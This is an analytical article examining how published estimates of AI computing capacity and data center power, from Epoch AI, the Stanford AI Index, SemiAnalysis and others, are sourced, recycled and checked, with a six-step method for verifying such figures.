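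In the latest TOP500 list, from November 16, 2026, only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever according to TOP500 (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that the United States had 163 systems and China 18. However, Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting new machines years earlier. All 500 systems together reached a measured 64-bit speed of 19.57 × 10^18 operations per second. Colossus 2 is rated at about 2,900 × 10^18, but that is a theoretical 8-bit peak, so the roughly 150-fold difference doesn't show how much faster it is than the whole list.

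### The AI Index and the maps

Policy papers often cite Stanford University's AI Index alongside Epoch. For computing, the two are mostly the same source. In the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), at least 20 charts credit Epoch:

- all 14 on notable models, including their number, origin, size and training compute
- all four on chips, world computing capacity and power capacity
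- two on the energy efficiency of chips and the power needed for training

A paper that cites both organizations for growth of 3.3-fold a year in computing capacity therefore has one source for it.

Copying can also introduce new errors. Stanford HAI's chart shows a world total of 17.1 million H100e for the end of 2025, but the rows of Epoch's January table add up to 18.1 million. Nvidia's and Google's totals are the same in both. The difference of one million matches AMD's total in Epoch's table. That table had no AMD sales for the last quarter of 2025, and Stanford HAI seems to have left all of AMD's earlier chips out of that quarter's total as well.

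Stanford HAI took the chapter's country ranking of data centers from the directory Cloudscene, not from Epoch. Cloudscene lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. The ranking is independent of Epoch's data, but it ignores size, so a small server building counts as much as Colossus 2. In Epoch's cluster data, China was a clear second in computing power. The Oxford Internet Institute's maps have a similar limit, since they show which countries cloud companies rent out AI chips in, but not how many chips are there.

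Other public maps reuse Epoch's work. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists Epoch's data as the baseline for its tracker, computecompute.org. The tracker adds air permits, planning records and land ownership from places such as Virginia, California and Ireland, and only these additions can serve as a check on Epoch's figures. Globaia publishes a data file whose entry for Alibaba's Zhangbei site lists 213,211 Nvidia H20 chips and links to Epoch's page. GDELT Cloud, a data service, includes Epoch's free data center registry in two of its paid plans.

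Directories such as Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's atlas compile lists from permits, news and other open sources. The Federation of American Scientists warns that these lists vary in completeness and accuracy. They can help confirm that a site exists and who owns it, but are less useful for checking how many chips it has.

### SemiAnalysis and Omdia

The most detailed alternatives are commercial. SemiAnalysis sells a model of the data center industry that covers about 5,000 facilities, roughly 50 times as many as Epoch's hub, though many of them do no AI work. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the model draws on property records, permits, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, which are read with the help of software. Omdia, which estimates how many chips the large buyers purchase, also sells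 its research. Neither firm has a public version that outsiders can download and recalculate, so most people see only the numbers that appear in the firms' articles or in news reports.

The samples SemiAnalysis has published have a mixed record. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a report on xAI's second Memphis site, estimated that the cooling installed by August 2025 was enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX's later filing gave the same number for the first cluster. But Nvidia's disclosed Blackwell shipments fit HSBC's prices for GB200 racks better than SemiAnalysis's higher prices.

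Since the firms work separately from Epoch, their estimates look like natural checks on its figures. Often they are inputs:

| Epoch's estimate | Outside source behind it |
|---|---|
| Large buyers' shares of Nvidia's chips in 2024 | Bloomberg's analysts and Omdia |
| Meta's and Microsoft's shares of AMD's chips | Omdia |
| Mix of Huawei's chips in 2025 | SemiAnalysis |
| GPT-4's training compute | SemiAnalysis's analysis of leaked data |
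| Hyperscalers' purchases of Blackwell racks | The Information, among others |

Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is within 4% of SemiAnalysis's, but that isn't evidence that either is accurate, because Epoch took its mix of chips from SemiAnalysis. Bernstein's much lower figure is a better indication of how much separate estimates can differ.

### One estimate in four articles

News coverage of the November Top500 shows how a single estimate can seem to have several sources. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's organizers saying that five American hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of global AI compute in late 2025. The quoted passage gives no source. Tom's Hardware gives the same percentage right after a figure it credits to Epoch. Playtech's *China deține în continuare cel mai puternic supercomputer din lume* (2026), a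 Romanian article that cites Tom's Hardware, credits the percentage to Epoch.

Counting the organizers' own announcement, four publications give the figure, but all of them trace back to Epoch's ownership data. Epoch inferred much of that data from Nvidia's revenue and analysts' estimates, so if Epoch divided ownership wrongly, all four publications are wrong by the same amount. The wording also changed as the figure spread. Playtech describes the five companies as cloud infrastructure providers, but one of them, Meta, has no cloud business.

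Two figures in the same coverage are similar but measure different things. Tom's Hardware puts the world's installed AI computing at more than 15 million H100e, which is Epoch's launch total from January for chips sold by the end of 2025. ITPro puts the largest known AI data centers at 15.8 million H100e, which is the capacity of the 96 sites Epoch was tracking in November 2026. Those sites hold less than half of the world's total.

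### Which site was first to reach a gigawatt

SemiAnalysis and Epoch have also disagreed in public. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in the headline of their SemiAnalysis article. Two months later, Epoch AI forecast that Amazon's New Carlisle site would reach a gigawatt first, in January 2026, followed by Colossus 2 in February. At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth, with Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, in the first two places.

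Google's lead depends on how a site is defined and which computing is counted. SemiAnalysis ranks groups of campuses connected by fast networks, while Epoch counts buildings as one site only if they are close together. SemiAnalysis also included ordinary cloud computing. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus cluster had over 1 GW in total but only about 500 MW for AI. Epoch puts New Carlisle at 626 MW of IT power in January 2026, so a ranking of AI capacity alone would probably have placed it above Columbus.

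Different definitions of the 1 GW threshold don't explain the disagreement about Colossus 2. Data Center Richness describes Epoch's threshold as 1 GW of IT power, but Epoch AI uses total facility power. At Epoch's default ratios, a hyperscaler's site reaches 1 GW with 833 MW of IT power, while Colossus 2 needs only 714 MW. Using total power therefore favors Colossus 2, but in Epoch's current record, New Carlisle reached 1 GW first, in March 2026, and Colossus 2 reached it in June. New Carlisle was also first to reach 1 GW of IT power, in October.

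The two trackers also agreed closely on what was already at the site. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025 and Epoch counted 121 in September, and both estimated about 200 MW of cooling. They differed over how quickly xAI would build the rest. The free part of SemiAnalysis's article gives little support for its headline. In it, SemiAnalysis reports that the turbine supplier Solaris expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, of which about 240 MW was at Colossus 1, and questions whether xAI could afford the expansion. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* repeated the article's projections without adding evidence.

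Epoch probably got the order of the two sites right, but both of its dates were too early. However, this conclusion relies on Epoch's own record, and New Carlisle is one of the hardest sites to measure. An error within Epoch's usual factor of 1.4 could move either date by more than three months.

### Six steps for checking a figure

A figure for AI computing or power is worth checking in this order:

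1. Identify what it counts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* gives New Carlisle 1.1 GW, and Epoch's September ranking gives it 910 MW. The first is facility power and the second IT power, and at a ratio of 1.2 they agree.
2. Find the date it describes and the edition it comes from. In the ranking that Epoch AI updated on November 6, 2026, New Carlisle was the largest site, but by the end of the month Colossus 2 was.
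3. Follow it back to its first publication, and see whether a company disclosed it or an analyst inferred it.
4. Look for an interval, and for what the interval leaves out.
5. Estimate the number in a second way that doesn't use the same source.
6. Work out in which direction it is more likely to be wrong.

The fifth step takes the most work and is the easiest to get wrong. It might have caught Epoch's Trainium2 error. The first step alone would have exposed the problem with the graphic showing 79 million H100e.

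### The AI Index's 29.6 gigawatts

Stanford HAI reports that the power capacity of AI data centers reached 29.6 GW by the end of 2025, nearly enough for New York state at peak demand. This figure is calculated from chip sales, not from a survey of buildings. In Epoch's data, the AI chips sold since 2022 have a total rated draw of 11.8 GW, which is multiplied by about 2.5 to account for the rest of the servers, networking and cooling. The result is the facility power that those chips would need if all of them were running.

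The chip figures match Epoch's January table, which overcounted Trainium2 and left out most of the last quarter's sales. Correcting the Trainium2 count would lower the total by about 1.2 GW, and adding the missing sales would raise it by roughly 3 GW, so the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 31 or 32 GW.

Nobody disclosed the 29.6 GW figure, and it has no uncertainty interval. The multiplier is an obvious source of error, since using the factor of roughly two that Epoch applied when it launched its sales data would lower the total to 23.6 GW.

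Company disclosures provide a test of the multiplier. CoreWeave added about 1,470 W of capacity for each new GPU in 2024, and most of those GPUs were Hopper chips rated at 700 W. With cooling and losses included, total power was 2.5 to 2.9 times the chip rating. SpaceX's filing lists 210 MW for 110,000 GB200 chips rated at about 1,200 W, which gives a ratio of 2.2 to 2.5 after adding Epoch's allowances for other equipment and cooling. A multiplier of 2.5 is therefore reasonable, though perhaps slightly high for the newest chips.

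Nvidia's own count also provides a partial check on the number of chips. Nvidia says it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Their rated power draw is about 6.4 GW, or 16 GW after the multiplier, so Nvidia's count supports more than half of the total without relying on Epoch's price estimates. The rest includes Google's TPUs, for which there is no comparable disclosure.

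Epoch's data center hub may not be another independent check on the AI Index's figure. Its 99 sites have 20.4 GW of facility power and an estimated 46% of the world's computing capacity, which suggests about 44 GW worldwide in November 2026. When Epoch AI launched the hub, it calculated the sites' share by dividing their capacity by its estimate of chips delivered. If it still does, the 44 GW estimate depends on the same sales estimates as the AI Index's figure.

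29.6 GW is probably too high an estimate for data centers in operation, because many of the chips were still waiting to be installed. The same chart shows 27.3 GW for chips sold by the end of September 2025 and 22.0 GW for those sold by the end of June. If installation takes one or two quarters, data centers with a capacity of roughly 22 to 27 GW were running at the end of the year. Their average consumption would have been lower.
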